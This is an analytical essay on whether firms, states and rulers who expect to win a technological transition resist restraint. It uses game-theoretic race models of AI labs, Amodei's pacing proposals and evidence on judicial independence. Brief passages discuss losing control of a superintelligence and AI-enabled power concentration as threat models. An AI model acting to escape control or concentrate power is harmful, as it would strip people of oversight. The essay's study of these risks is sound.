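# Power, corruption and the incentives of those who expect to win a technological transition

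## The argument and what it claims

Economists, historians and critics of the technology industry often argue that the people, firms and states who expect to come out ahead in a technological transition have weak reasons to accept limits on it, or to share what it yields. They have said it of the factory owners of early industrial Britain, and they now say it of the companies that build artificial intelligence. Spelled out, the argument is a chain of five claims:

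1. Some actors expect to gain from a transition.
2. Restraint costs those actors more than it costs others.
3. Their growing power weakens their own self-restraint.
4. That power also helps them persuade the public and weaken the institutions that could stop them.
5. So they share the gains late, or only under pressure.

Claims 1 and 2 are about incentives, and they could be true even of a decent person who can work out the payoffs. Claim 3 is about character, and claim 4 is about institutions. Claim 5 is a prediction that we can test against history. Any one of these claims can be false while the rest are true.

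*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, claims that the actors with the most influence over AI development have strong incentives to resist environmental regulation. But those incentives depend on the rule. A rule that binds every competitor may put the leader at little disadvantage, and some rules benefit it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who observed that regulation tends to arise when a small group stands to gain much and can organise for it, and the wider public is unlikely to notice or resist the cost. It describes large technology firms as ideally placed to get laws of this kind. If so, a firm's call for regulation is weak evidence that the firm will give anything up.

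The claim about character is best known from Lord Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt, but people also use those words to make a claim about incentives. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists "power corrupts" among its reasons for worry, then explains that rulers whose position was secure would have no incentive to keep serving other people's interests and would suffer nothing if they stopped. This incentive argument doesn't depend on rulers becoming worse people, so evidence that power leaves people's morals unchanged would refute Acton's claim but not this one.

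Control of institutions is one route to power, and it has many precedents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, cites the American Gilded Age and the East India Company as cases in which companies captured the state or took on some of its features. Persuasion is a second route, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson treat as a source of power in its own right. But a powerful actor can still face checks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that, in the case of AI, concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Anyone who relies on claim 4 must explain the same two things.

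At least one large case supports the prediction. In *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, Johnson told Viswanath that the British waited about 120 years, from the 1720s to the 1840s, for the Industrial Revolution to benefit people generally, and that in the 1840s children as young as six still pushed coal carts underground. Acemoglu added that sharing the gains required a complete change in British institutions, which the elites and the upper middle classes resisted. This history fits the chain but does not show that the chain was the only cause of the delay. Acemoglu also attributes the delay to the early machinery, most of which replaced workers without making the remaining ones more productive, so employers had no strong reason to pay more. Wages could therefore have lagged for a long time even if employers were neither corrupt nor politically cunning.

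### Terms

It is easy to win or lose this argument by sliding between meanings, so the main words need fixed ones.

- A *transition* is a change in technology large enough to alter who holds wealth and power. The car did this to the town blacksmith, and to whoever opened the first garage.
- An *expected winner* is an actor who believes it will probably hold more wealth or power after the transition than before. The belief may be wrong. A shopkeeper who hears that a railway station will open next door is an expected winner even if the railway later builds it across town.
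- *Restraint* is a limit on how fast, how riskily or for whose benefit an actor may pursue the transition. A speed limit outside a school is restraint on drivers.
- *Levelling restraint* costs the leader its lead or its larger share. In a handicap horse race, the best horse carries the most weight.
- *Position-preserving restraint* slows or burdens everyone but leaves their order unchanged. On a mountain road with a no-overtaking sign, the car in front stays in front.
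- An *elite* is the small group that controls most political or economic decisions in a given society. A village football club may have one too: the chair, the treasurer and the farmer who owns the field.
- *Formal power* is power that law or office confers, such as a vote or a veto. Each member of the club has a vote at the annual meeting.
- *Actual power* comes from money, force, organisation or the ability to persuade, whatever the law says. The farmer may have no vote at all, but nobody plays if he locks the gate.
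- An *institutional check* is a body or rule able to stop, expose or remove a power-holder, such as a court, a legislature, an election or a free press. In the club it might be an outside accountant who reads the treasurer's books.
- A *commitment problem* arises when nobody believes a promise because the one who makes it will later be free to break it and will gain by doing so. A lodger who offers to pay his arrears once he has moved out has this problem.
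- *Voluntary redistribution* is a transfer of wealth or power that an elite accepts without a credible threat and without receiving something of equal value. A lottery winner who splits the prize with colleagues who had no share in the ticket does the same on a small scale.

The difference between levelling and position-preserving restraint matters most when a leader asks for limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies slow down together, and wrote that they could do so "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That is position-preserving restraint, which an expected winner can support without contradicting any of the five claims. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was currently winning the race, and asked who should set the pace. The proposal also included a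 step that Anthropic took alone, giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. A burden that only the leader carries is better evidence that it is willing to accept limits, but it is levelling restraint only if it reduces the leader's lead.

### Limits on conduct and shares of the gains

People usually make the argument without separating two things that an expected winner might refuse. One is a limit on conduct, such as how fast they may move and what risks they may take. The other is redistribution of the gains. Someone can accept either one and refuse the other. For example, a factory owner can welcome safety inspections but fight every wage claim, or endow a hospital but keep inspectors out.

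In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei argued for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular. He reported that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and said that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well. On pace, he came close to the second owner, calling it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow the technology, because authoritarian states would carry on. He did back some regulation of AI companies, as well as export controls on chips, which restrain rivals. By September he had come to support slowing down.

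A tax takes part of an actor's winnings but leaves it free to win them, whereas a limit on conduct may determine whether it wins at all. Someone who expects an enormous prize may therefore prefer a heavy tax to a year's delay. A founder can also give away wealth without giving up power, by donating billions in cash and keeping the shares that carry the votes. Generous donations are therefore evidence of a willingness to share wealth, but they provide rather little evidence about whether the donor would accept a limit on speed or a loss of control.

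### Five kinds of concession

When an elite does part with something, the interesting question is why. The reasons sort into five classes.

| Class | What marks it | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Given freely | No credible threat, and nothing of equal value in return | A retiring owner gives the shop to its staff |
| Given in self-interest | The elite expects to gain from the change itself, without a deal | An employer raises wages so that fewer people quit |
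| Bargained for | Another party hands over something of comparable value | A landlord lowers the rent in return for a longer lease |
| Conceded under threat | The elite believes that refusal would cost it more | A firm gives way on the eve of a strike |
| Lost by miscalculation | The elite takes a step to protect its position, and the step backfires | A club chair calls a confidence vote he is sure to win, and loses |

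The claim that elites share late or under pressure can be tested only if cases are sorted by why the elite shared, since a determined defender can find "pressure" behind any reform. Redistribution is strictly voluntary only when the elite gives freely, and a clear case of this would count directly against the claim. A concession made out of self-interest also weakens the argument, because it suggests that the winner loses less by sharing than the argument assumes. Concessions under threat fit the prediction, as do bargains that the elite would not make until the other side had built up some strength. A concession made by miscalculation is almost no evidence of whether the elite was willing to share.

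Some concessions fit more than one category. Johnson told Viswanath that American unions of the mid-twentieth century accepted new machinery on the condition that employers trained workers to use it and paid them accordingly. This bargain also had a threat behind it, because, as Acemoglu stressed, the New Deal and the Second World War had made the labour movement much stronger. Amodei argues that billionaires should support a well-designed tax now because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob", and a billionaire who agrees could be acting from self-interest or under threat. A workable rule is to classify a concession as made under threat if the records show that the elite feared a specific loss when it acted, such as a strike, a revolt or a hostile law, and as self-interest if they show only a vague unease about the future. The elite's own later account deserves some suspicion,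 because people who gave way out of fear have a reason to remember it as generosity.

### Why people now ask this about AI

Earlier technologies also shifted power. 80,000 Hours says the printing press helped move it from the church to city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists. It thinks AI is different because a single technology could replace many kinds of human labour at once.

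Replacing workers with AI would affect the checks on leaders more than their character. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone leading an undertaking that large has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable. A leader with an AI workforce would not have to, and workers whom nobody needs would gain nothing by striking. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes, but this reason would fade if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. 80,000 Hours calls its economic routes to concentrated power "quite speculative" and gives reasons why power might stay spread out, such as that lagging developers may catch up. The timing is also very uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but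 did not give the same odds to the automation of all occupations until 2116.

There are few expected winners, at least for now. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, from the commentator Alberto's newsletter, names two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, as dominating the frontier. States reason in the same way. According to Alberto, President Trump answered the call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposed slowdown an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

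Amodei, one of the most likely winners of the transition, has made much of this argument himself. In January 2026 he called AI a "glittering prize", with trillions of dollars a year at stake, and said this made it very hard to impose any restraint on it. He also listed AI companies among the actors who might misuse the technology to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party and two other groups of states, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of an AI company.

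### The rival view

One could also expect the opposite from the same actors, because those who lead may have the most to lose from a disaster and the most to gain from order. The biggest shipowner in a harbour similarly has the best reason to pay for a lighthouse. The research group AI Impacts argues that moving fast on AI is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. Many people are racing, but that doesn't show that racing benefits them, because they may be wrong about what will be rewarded.

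80,000 Hours makes a version of this objection to the argument's first claim. It argues that most of today's powerful people would lose out under extreme concentration of power, so most of them have an interest in preventing it. In the same profile, it also warns that the actors who could gain are mostly very powerful already and might oppose safeguards. These two points are compatible, but it is unclear whether the powerful people who would lose can recognise this in time and organise against the few who would not.

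Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that leadership itself can be useful for safety, because a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practice when recruits and customers start asking them for the same thing. He is Anthropic's chief executive, and by his account the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

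The rival view requires a leader to believe both that disaster is likely enough to worry about and that its own restraint would make disaster less likely. The second belief is harder to sustain, because a company that slows down alone may change only which company builds the technology first. Amodei gave this reason in January 2026 for thinking a slowdown hopeless, arguing that if one company did not build the technology, others would do so nearly as fast.

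## How the expectation of winning changes the price of restraint

For an actor that expects to win, restraint means giving up part of a prize it thinks it will probably get. How large this sacrifice seems depends on how sure the actor is of winning and on what it would lose in a disaster. The small model that follows is an illustration made for this text, with invented numbers.

### When a likely winner refuses a level share

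An actor in a race wins with probability p and gets W, or loses and gets S. Without restraint, a disaster happens with probability r, which wipes out the prizes and costs the actor D. Levelling restraint lowers the probability of disaster to s and gives every actor the same amount M, whoever was ahead. The actor compares two expected payoffs:

```
Without restraint:   (1 - r) × [pW + (1 - p)S]  -  rD
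With restraint:      (1 - s) × M  -  sD
```

Racing is worth more, and the actor refuses restraint, once p exceeds a threshold:

```
p* = ( [(1 - s)M + (r - s)D] / (1 - r)  -  S ) / (W - S)
```

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and restraint gives the actor a level share worth 40 while cutting the risk of disaster from 10% to 2%. If the actor would lose 100 in a disaster, racing is the better choice when its chance of winning is above about 52%. An actor that puts its chance at 60% refuses restraint, because it expects 44 from racing and about 37 from restraint. If it would lose 500 in a disaster, the threshold rises to 88% and the same actor accepts restraint. If it would lose more than about 635, it accepts restraint even when it is certain of winning.

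If two rivals judge their chances of winning correctly, those chances add up to 100%. When each would lose 100 in a disaster, both accept an agreement on restraint only if the race is almost even. In a 60–40 race, the follower would sign and the leader would not. The leader could promise to race now and share the prize afterwards, but this would run into the commitment problem, because the leader could break its promise after winning.

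### Restraint that keeps the order

Now suppose a limit doesn't change any actor's chance of winning but reduces whatever each would have received by a share k. With the same risks, accepting the limit raises an actor's chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to 98%. The actor could give up about 8% of its prize and still expect to keep as much as before, since 0.98 × 0.92 is roughly 0.90, and it would also be less likely to suffer the loss D. So it accepts any such limit if k is below about 8%, whatever its chance of winning and however large the prize.

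If the limit takes more than 8% of the expected prize, the extra safety doesn't restore all of that loss, and only the smaller chance of suffering D can make up the difference. A larger prize increases the loss but not the benefit of avoiding D. Suppose the limit takes 10% and a disaster would mean a loss of 100. An actor that is sure of winning a prize of 100 still accepts the limit, but if the prize is 1,000, the actor refuses once it puts its chance of winning above about 44%. Amodei's remark that the size of the prize makes AI hard to restrain is therefore right about limits that take a large share of the prize, and much less so about limits that take a small share.

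The expectation of winning helps explain why a leader would oppose restraint that would let rivals catch up, but it is a weaker explanation for opposing limits that sacrifice little and preserve the ranking of competitors. A leader that opposes even a short pause binding every rival probably thinks that the danger is small or that its rivals would cheat.

### What moves the threshold

In the formula, D is the actor's own loss, which may be a small part of the total damage. If a disaster would cause 500 units of harm and the actor would bear a fifth of it, D is 100 instead of 500, and the actor's threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.52. A factory's owners discount the harm of polluting a river in the same way when only the town downstream drinks the water.

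Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each lab gains from arriving early but counts only its own part of the danger that its speed adds. In Gan's scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, so they shouldn't be read as an estimate of the real risk.

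Gan calculated how much of the gap between racing and the common rule comes from losses that each lab ignores, and how much from the contest for the prize. The split depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap when full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 44% when it carries a 25% chance. So making a company answer for all the harm it causes would help, but the prize for coming first would still push it to go faster than the companies would jointly choose. Safety audits wouldn't remove that incentive either. In Gan's model, the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 doesn't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

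Overconfidence can prevent an agreement that would have left both sides better off. Suppose two equally matched rivals each put their chance of winning at 60%, and each would lose 100 in a disaster. Both refuse an equal share, because their estimates are above 0.52, the threshold for refusing. Had they known that their real chance was 50%, both would have accepted, because restraint is worth about 37 to each of them and racing is worth 35. Races probably attract people who make this mistake, since anyone who doubted that they could win had less reason to enter. Underestimating the risk of disaster can also prevent agreement. An actor that puts the risk from unrestrained racing at 4%, when it is really 10%, has a threshold of 0.43 and refuses even if it knows that its chance of winning is only 50%.

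Some rules also change who is likely to win. Suppose a safety rule reduces the prize from 100 to 90 for whoever wins, but burdens small companies more and so raises the leader's chance of winning from 60% to 70%. The leader's expected prize rises from 60 to 63, while its rival's falls from 40 to 27. The leader gains even if the rule makes nobody safer. A large flat licence fee similarly helps a taxi firm with 500 cars, which can easily pay it, by driving out owners with only one car.

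After the heads of leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits, as Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but a rule that entrenches the leader may still reduce the danger. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can reduce risk and be self-enforcing. To find out whether a leading company wants safety or protection from competition, one could ask whether it would still back a rule if it charged larger companies a higher fee.

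### A race in which teams can cut corners

We have assumed so far that an actor can't improve its own odds of winning, but in most races it can do so by taking fewer precautions. The best-known model of this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

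Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that gives up a tiny amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, where s is the safety level the teams have chosen, so the gain is ε × se/μ. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the one case in n in which the team wins anyway. Gain and cost balance at

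```
s = μ / (en)
```

and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take full precautions. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity brings the risk for two teams down to zero.

Information about capability raises the risk from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five, whether each team learns only its own capability or every team's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

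These results suggest that expected winners are not the least willing to be careful. A team that knows only its own capability chooses more safety the more capable it is. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses more safety as its lead grows. A leader far in front can take precautions and still win, but it becomes reckless when the race is close.

Some experimental evidence supports this, though it is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Among 338 participants, players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often, and players who were ahead tended to choose it less. The opponent's previous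 move was the most robust predictor of a player's choice.

However, the preregistered hypotheses were about the level of risk and people's taste for it, and the data supported neither. The researchers turned to race position afterwards. The effect of position when both players had just played safe was significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how leaders behave when a disaster would affect everyone.

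Later models complicate the result about information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce competition if states learn that they are far apart, or increase it if they learn that they are close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Secrecy makes it more tempting to break a joint slowdown, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

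The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the situations differ. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and have no agreement to enforce, so not knowing about each other does them no harm. Firms trying to hold each other to a slowdown need to see what the others are doing.

### Would informed rivals rather hold back together?

A leader willing to accept a limit may still fear that its rival won't. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that people who say a rival will build the technology if they don't are describing a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

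*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that can either develop very capable AI at a baseline pace or hurry and neglect the risks. Countries are more likely to hurry when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. Both countries in the model have the same information and beliefs, so it does not cover a country that expects to win.

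In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that well-informed states face a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only because it expects the other to. They start from the assumptions of people who want to race. Racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything, makes sense only if the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and if states know this. But then a state close to success gives its nuclear-armed rivals a reason to attack first. It may also lose control of the superintelligence, which would be stronger than any army. Even if it avoids both dangers, the few people in charge of the project would hold enough power to overthrow their own democracy. Winning the race is therefore worth much less than it first appears.

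Which dilemma the rivals are in depends on the numbers. Return to the illustrative model, with a prize of 100, and give two equal rivals the option of a limit that costs 5% of the prize. If both accept, the risk of disaster falls from 10% to 2%. If only one accepts, its chance of winning drops to 30% and the risk falls only to 8%. Gan finds the same weakness in lone restraint, since a lab that slows down by itself gets its rivals to slow only part of the way. The expected payoffs are:

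| What happens | Disaster costs each actor 100 | Disaster costs each actor 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 45 | 37 |
| The actor races and its rival holds back | 56 | 24 |
| Both race | 35 | −5 |
| The actor holds back and its rival races | 18 | −14 |

If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 500, holding back is better as long as the rival does too, which makes it a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman therefore disagree with those who see a prisoner's dilemma mainly about how dangerous a race would be for the states in it, and game theory can't settle that question.

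An actor in a trust dilemma doesn't need to be certain that its rival will hold back. With the values in the table's right-hand column, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 42% chance that the rival will do the same. If a disaster meant a loss of 700, a 17% chance would be enough. Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning to argue that a treaty on superintelligence could work even if verification were far from perfect. Governments could spot the construction of enormous data centres from outside, and whistleblowers and auditors could provide further evidence.

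They also admit that a state focused on its own survival might race anyway. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build one because that carries the lower risk.

The trust dilemma treats the two sides as alike, so it reveals little about how an expected winner would act. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models a race in which one state has a lead. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing removes that risk but lets a racing rival gain ground. The preprint's formulas can be applied to a winner-takes-all contest in which there is little doubt about what the technology requires and the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both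 sides pause. This leader prefers to pause, even if its rival keeps racing, once the harm from a catastrophe would be about as large as the value of winning. The laggard keeps racing until the harm would be about 3.7 times as large. Fudenberg and Koh describe a similar pattern, in which the leading firm stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits, while the firm behind it races to catch up.

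The likely winner here accepts restraint, unlike the one at the start of this section, because a pause leaves it the likely winner. Racing would add little to its 90% chance of winning and would risk catastrophe. If restraint instead meant sharing the prize equally, the same 90% chance would be a reason to refuse. When a pause preserves who is ahead, the reluctant party may well be the one that expects to lose.

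Laggards sometimes hold back too. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before they know how to make them safe, found that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up.

Countries also sometimes show restraint without a treaty. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that they barely pursue human cloning or the genetic manipulation of humans, although these might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement forbids it. Grace guesses that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. These cases are good evidence against the claim that valuable technologies always get built. They are weaker evidence about expected winners, because no state seems to have believed that cloning would put it permanently ahead of the others.

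### Agreeing before anyone knows who is ahead

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that self-interested people agree on fair rules more easily when they don't know what position they will later hold. Someone choosing a general and lasting rule can't tell whether it will help or hurt them in each later decision, so they have a selfish reason to pick one they could accept either way. Card players, for example, settle the rules before the deal, and would find it much harder to agree once they had seen their hands.

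The threshold model gives the same result. Two rivals who know nothing about their positions each put their chance of winning at 50%, and each accepts an equal share if it would lose 100 in a disaster. Once one of them learns that its chance is 60%, it refuses the equal share, although the danger hasn't changed. A governing party that expects to lose office one day has a similar reason to protect independent courts.

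Actors who already expect to win have little reason to accept limits on the winner, because they think the limits would bind them. But an actor may know who leads today and have no idea who will lead in ten years. A leader that would refuse a limit now might therefore accept the same limit if it took effect in ten years, provided that whoever is ahead by then can't easily reopen the agreement.

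## Do those who expect to stay on top refuse limits?

Courts are one of the few places where we can check this reasoning against data, because independent judges limit whoever holds power and political scientists can roughly estimate how likely a ruler is to lose it. If rulers who expect to stay in power refuse limits, they should keep their judges obedient, while rulers who may soon be out of office should leave judges alone. Some evidence supports this, but the effect among dictators is small, and some rulers who fear losing power interfere with judges instead.

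### Independent courts as insurance

Political scientists' insurance theory of judicial independence holds that rulers accept independent judges as protection in case they lose office. A ruler who controls the judges wins his cases, but if he loses office, his successor can take over the same judges and use them to jail him, seize his property or undo his laws. If the judges are independent, he loses some cases while in office but is better protected afterward. A ruler who is sure of staying in office would lose those cases and never need the protection.

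An early version of the argument, in Landes and Posner's *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), was about the survival of laws rather than politicians. Interest groups reward politicians for passing a law, and value it more if it will last. As Aydın explains in *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013), politicians who pressure the courts undermine this trade, because the groups can see that the law won't outlive the government that passed it. The argument has a gap, though, because each politician gains by pressuring a judge in his own case while all of them share the damage. They might all want independent courts and still fail to get them.

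Ramseyer (1994) linked judicial independence to elections. A party that expects to spend time in opposition may accept judges its rivals appointed, even though this weakens it in office, because its own appointees will still have influence when it is out of power. According to Popova's chapter *Judges and Politicians*, Ramseyer used this to explain why Japan's courts had little independence. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party didn't fear going into opposition, so it saw no need to make them independent. Ginsburg (2003), who gave the insurance theory its name, used it to explain why East Asian countries let courts review laws.

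The PRI had ruled Mexico for almost seven decades when it freed the Supreme Court from its control. By 1994 the party could no longer control state and city politics and wasn't sure of keeping the national government. When President Ernesto Zedillo took office that December, he proposed a reform that let the court strike down laws. Finkel argues in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* that the party accepted the risk of losing cases in the short term to protect itself in case it lost office.

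The details of the reform fit this motive. One third of a legislature's members could now challenge a law that the legislature had passed, a useful right for a party that expects to become a large minority. But striking down a law took eight of the eleven justices, and the court couldn't review electoral laws, including the rules that had given the PRI 74% of the seats in the Senate for 48% of the vote. The PRI had insured itself against losing office while protecting the rules that helped it stay there. An electoral reform partly lifted the ban on reviewing electoral laws in 1996, and in 1998 the court ruled against the PRI on a key political issue. The party had accepted limits out of self-interest, and only when it had reason to doubt its future. In *Judicial Reform in Argentina in the 1990s*, Finkel likewise found that a ruling party became more likely to carry out judicial reform as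 its chance of re-election fell.

A party that makes the courts independent still needs its rivals to leave them independent after it loses power. In *When the Devil Turns …*, Stephenson (2003) models independent courts as a way for competing parties to hold each other to mutual restraint. This works only if the parties compete closely enough that each can expect to be out of power some of the time. Judges must also keep their rulings moderate, since a party that always loses in court has no reason to protect the courts' independence. Both parties must also dislike risk and care enough about the future to give up something now.

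### Do rulers who fear losing free their judges?

Leaders have reason to accept independent courts as insurance only if those courts protect them after they leave office. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, studied what happened to leaders after they left office between 1960 and 2004, and found that those in countries with more independent courts were significantly more likely to go unpunished. The courts may not explain the whole difference, because countries with a habit of peaceful politics probably have both more independent judges and successors who are less inclined to punish former leaders.

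The need for insurance also depends on how bad it is to lose. A prime minister who expects a quiet retirement has less need of it than one whose predecessors all went to prison. In *The Demand for Insurance*, Epperly and Zeng (2025) therefore combined two measures: the strength of the opposition in the legislature and the share of the country's previous post-war leaders who had gone to prison, gone into exile or been killed. They studied 85 democracies from 1960 to 2006, comparing each country with itself over time. Judges were more independent when the combined measure was higher.

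This is better evidence than a comparison between countries, which may differ in many other ways. But a government that faces a strong opposition may want to attack the courts and lack the votes to do it. Boston and colleagues give a related explanation in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, in which nobody deliberately makes the courts independent as insurance. An ineffective legislature makes little policy and cannot check the judges, so the judges fill the policy gap.

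Dictators are a harder case, because most of them fall to coups or uprisings rather than elections. In *The “Case” for Independent Courts*, Davis (2024) studied autocracies from 1960 to 2010. Davis first estimated the risk that a regime would break down, given the leader's age, the level of civil unrest and whether the economy was in crisis. This estimate came from 2,528 country-years (one country in one year) and a hazard model, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. Davis treated the estimated risk as the leader's own sense of danger, then tested how it related to judicial independence, measured from 0 to 1, in 2,212 country-years. One more unit of estimated risk was associated with 0.015 more independence, with a standard error of 0.006.

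The effect is statistically distinguishable from zero but very small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.027. If one unit means a doubling of the baseline risk of breakdown, that doubling shifts judicial independence by 1.5% of the scale. In the same regression, a country that is 50% richer per head has courts that are more independent by about the same amount.

The measure of risk is also indirect, because it comes from a model that barely predicts regime breakdown, with an R² of 0.006 out of a possible 0.371. Davis prefers other tests for this kind of model, and they show that the three indicators together have some predictive power. But a leader can fall without his regime breaking down. A general ousted by his colleagues, for example, may lose everything while the regime survives. Age is also an odd indicator of risk, since a ruler who dies in office no longer needs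 protection from the courts, though his family might.

In Davis's results, longer tenure is also associated with more independence, by about 0.001 for each year in office. Fifteen more years in power are therefore associated with roughly as much extra independence as one more unit of risk. If long-serving dictators are the secure ones, the insurance theory predicts the opposite. But some of them may know their rule is nearing its end, so the result doesn't refute the theory.

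A dictator can also have a reason to free some courts that is unrelated to the risk of losing power. Davis gives the example of China, whose leaders accept some limits in commercial matters to reassure investors but keep political control. An actor that expects to stay on top may well accept such a limit, because it makes the country richer without threatening its rulers.

### Why a ruler in danger may want obedient judges

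A ruler who fears losing can also use the courts to stay in power. Popova argues that in new democracies, weak governments need obedient courts more than strong ones do. Courts there decide who may register as a candidate, whether the opposition may hold a rally, and whether its financial backers go to prison for tax evasion. When an election is close, even a local business dispute can matter if one of the companies funds the opposition.

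A small extension of the insurance argument shows when each motive wins. The numbers are again invented. A ruler prefers independent courts if

```
q × a × L  >  C + d × (V + L)
```

Here q is his chance of losing office if the courts are independent, L is the harm he would suffer from punishment after losing office, and a is the share of that harm that independent judges would prevent. C is the harm their rulings do him while he governs, and V is the value of staying in office. Obedient courts would lower his chance of losing by d.

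Suppose a ruler would lose 100 units of benefit by losing office and another 100 by being punished afterwards. Independent courts would halve the punishment, but their rulings would do him 10 units of harm whether or not he kept office. If he has a 10% chance of losing office, he refuses to free the courts because their protection is worth only 5 to him. At 50%, it is worth 25, so he frees them if obedient courts would not help him stay in office. But if obedient courts would cut his risk of losing office by more than 7.5 percentage points, he keeps them obedient. The insurance theory assumes that this reduction in risk is close to zero. Popova thinks it is large in new democracies, where a party may depend on one leader, one newspaper or a few rich backers, and a single verdict can ruin the party.

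Popova also doubts that independent courts protect a defeated ruler in such countries, because politicians there have little reason to trust that their rivals will respect the courts. Governments can also pressure judges easily, even without bribery. They can cut a court's budget, ignore its rulings or send the tax authorities after a judge, and the press may be too weak or too frightened to report it.

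This argument rests on a comparison between Russia and Ukraine. According to Aydın's summary of Popova's earlier work, Ukraine's elections were more competitive than Russia's during the parliamentary campaigns of 2002 and 2003, and its politicians had a stronger incentive to interfere with the courts. A strong government has means other than interfering with the courts. After the 2003 election, for example, Putin's regime changed the law on party registration instead of fighting over each registration in court. In Popova's view, this effectively finished two democratic parties as a political force by the 2007 election.

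The Russian example complicates the claim about expected winners. A secure ruler may leave judges alone because he can get what he wants without them. The courts then look independent but restrain him very little. A high score for judicial independence under a secure ruler is therefore weak evidence that he has accepted a limit on his power.

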